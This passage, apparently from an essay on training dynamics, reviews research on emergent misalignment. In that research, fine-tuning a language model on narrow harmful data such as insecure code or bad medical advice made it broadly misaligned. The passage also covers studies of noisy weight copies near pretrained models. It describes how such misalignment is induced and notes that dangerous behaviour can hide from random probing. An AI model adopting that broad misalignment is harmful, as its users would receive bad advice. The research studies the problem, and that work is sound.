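Even if the defenders are right about gases, their argument is weaker for training. The laws of mechanics preserve volume, so a set of microstates can change shape as it evolves, but its volume stays the same. If we choose a gas's starting microstate at random from all possible ones, the chance of finding it in any region later is that region's share of the volume. Gradient descent doesn't preserve volume. Developers use it because it carries nearly all starting weights into the tiny part of parameter space where networks fit the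 data. The optimizer's probability density in that part is therefore enormous, and the volume hypothesis holds only if the density is spread fairly evenly there.

### What lies near the starting weights

A current language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then shape its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning starts from one particular setting of the weights and usually stays close to it, so the result depends on which regions are nearby and which way the training examples push the weights. The volume of distant regions hardly matters. Being nearby isn't enough for fine-tuning to reach a region, though, since even a region with a probability of one in a billion is within 12 units of almost every random draw.

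#### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in general. They called this emergent misalignment. A small change to the model can cause it. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it in a model with 14 billion weights by adding adapters to just 9 layers. Adapters are small add-ons that leave the original weights alone, and these were rank 1, the simplest possible kind.

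A model trained on examples of bad behavior in only one area can learn to behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. To study why, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared this outcome with narrow misalignment, where the model behaves badly only in that area. Experts they surveyed in advance did not predict emergent misalignment. An online post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes the experiments in detail.

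The researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions. Training a model to give bad advice only on medicine was hard. When the researchers mixed in good advice on other subjects, the model still became generally misaligned with as little as a sixth of the data being bad advice, and with less than that it learned neither behaviour well. They succeeded by penalising any change in the model's answers outside medicine, measured by KL divergence. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

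They then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways:

- **Efficiency.** The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical examples, usually with a smaller change to the model.
- **Robustness.** When they added random noise to the fine-tuned weights, the narrow solution's loss rose faster.
- **Stability.** When they removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model became generally misaligned.

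These results hold for adapters of different sizes and for a still simpler change, a single vector added to the model's internal activity.

The general solution is more stable in these tests, but the tests don't show that training finds it because of its volume. The general solution is also closer to the original model, less sensitive to noise and lower in loss, and any of these could be the reason. The stability test suggests that volume isn't needed as an explanation. If training moves from the narrow solution to the general one as soon as the penalty is removed, the narrow solution wasn't a local minimum of the loss without the penalty, and gradient descent may simply have reduced that loss.

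One of the post's authors suggested why the general solution might have a lower loss. A narrowly misaligned model has to distinguish medical questions from others, which a generally misaligned model doesn't, and a confident mistake raises the loss sharply. Suppose the general model gives each bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.5. The narrow model does the same for 99 medical questions in 100, but misclassifies the last as non-medical and gives its bad answer a probability of one in a million. That one mistake adds about 0.13 nats to the narrow model's average loss.

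In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for better outcomes by training one model on one kind of harmful data with 29 different schedules for the size of the training steps. None produced a model that was better aligned in general with a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that the general solution doesn't depend on one particular schedule, but all 29 runs used the same pretrained model. They also found that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards, so the starting weights partly determine how the misalignment spreads.

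*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested the effect of pretraining more directly, by training small models from scratch in an artificial world of simple tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned version. After pretraining, the models learned the aligned versions, and the researchers then fine-tuned them on the misaligned version of one task. When that task was hard, misalignment spread more widely in models that had seen more misaligned data in pretraining. With more of that data, the rate of misaligned answers in other areas rose from about 20 to 37 per cent of the rate on the fine-tuned task. When the task was easy, the pretraining data made little difference. The effect of fine-tuning can therefore depend on the model's starting weights.

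Some evidence also suggests that emergent misalignment is less robust than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it, but found that a few aligned examples seemed to remove it almost at once. The result depended partly on superficial features of the data, such as the length of the answers. After correcting for this, the researchers could repeatedly switch the models between misaligned and aligned behavior, and they found no stable internal sign of the change. These findings suggest that aligned and misaligned settings lie close together, and that a little data can move a model between them in either direction. They don't contradict the stability test, which continued training on bad medical advice rather than on good examples.

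#### Thickets of skills

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) asked what share of the weight settings around a pretrained model are better than the model at a given task. They added random Gaussian noise to all the weights of models with between half a billion and 32 billion weights, then tested the noisy copies on arithmetic puzzles and other problems. The share of copies that beat the original rose steadily with model size. Most copies were better at one task and worse at others. They describe large models as surrounded by a thicket of experts, whereas good settings near a small model are rare.

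They turned this into a training method. It creates up to 5,000 noisy copies, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and combines their answers by vote. With the same training compute, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, though it must run 50 models for every answer. It failed completely on networks without pretraining. In a toy version, where a network had to continue a curve, useful variants appeared near its weights only after it had trained on many kinds of curve.

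Part of the improvement was superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised one model's score by 19 percentage points just by putting answers the model already had into the required format. Another 12.3 points came from problems the original model had got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), but doubt that the surrounding weights have much to do with them. Adding noise to a single block of layers gave most of the improvement. They then left the weights unchanged and added random numbers to the model's scores for each possible next token, using the same numbers for every question. They again kept the copies that did best and let them vote. On a set of harder mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, while noise in the weights raised it to 74.7 per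 cent. With equal numbers of copies, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 comparisons.

They attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting. With strong models, a majority vote among ordinary random samples did about as well on some tasks, although selection still helped weaker models. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out useful structure near pretrained weights. But it means the voting method's success isn't good evidence that the neighbourhood is full of experts.

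Random noise is also a poor guide to what fine-tuning can reach, because it moves the weights very little in any particular direction. In a model with 7 billion weights, noise of 0.001 per weight moves the model about 84 units in total, but typically only about 0.001 units along a direction chosen in advance. If a dangerous behaviour lay in that direction, thousands of noisy copies could all look harmless even though a short period of training would produce it.
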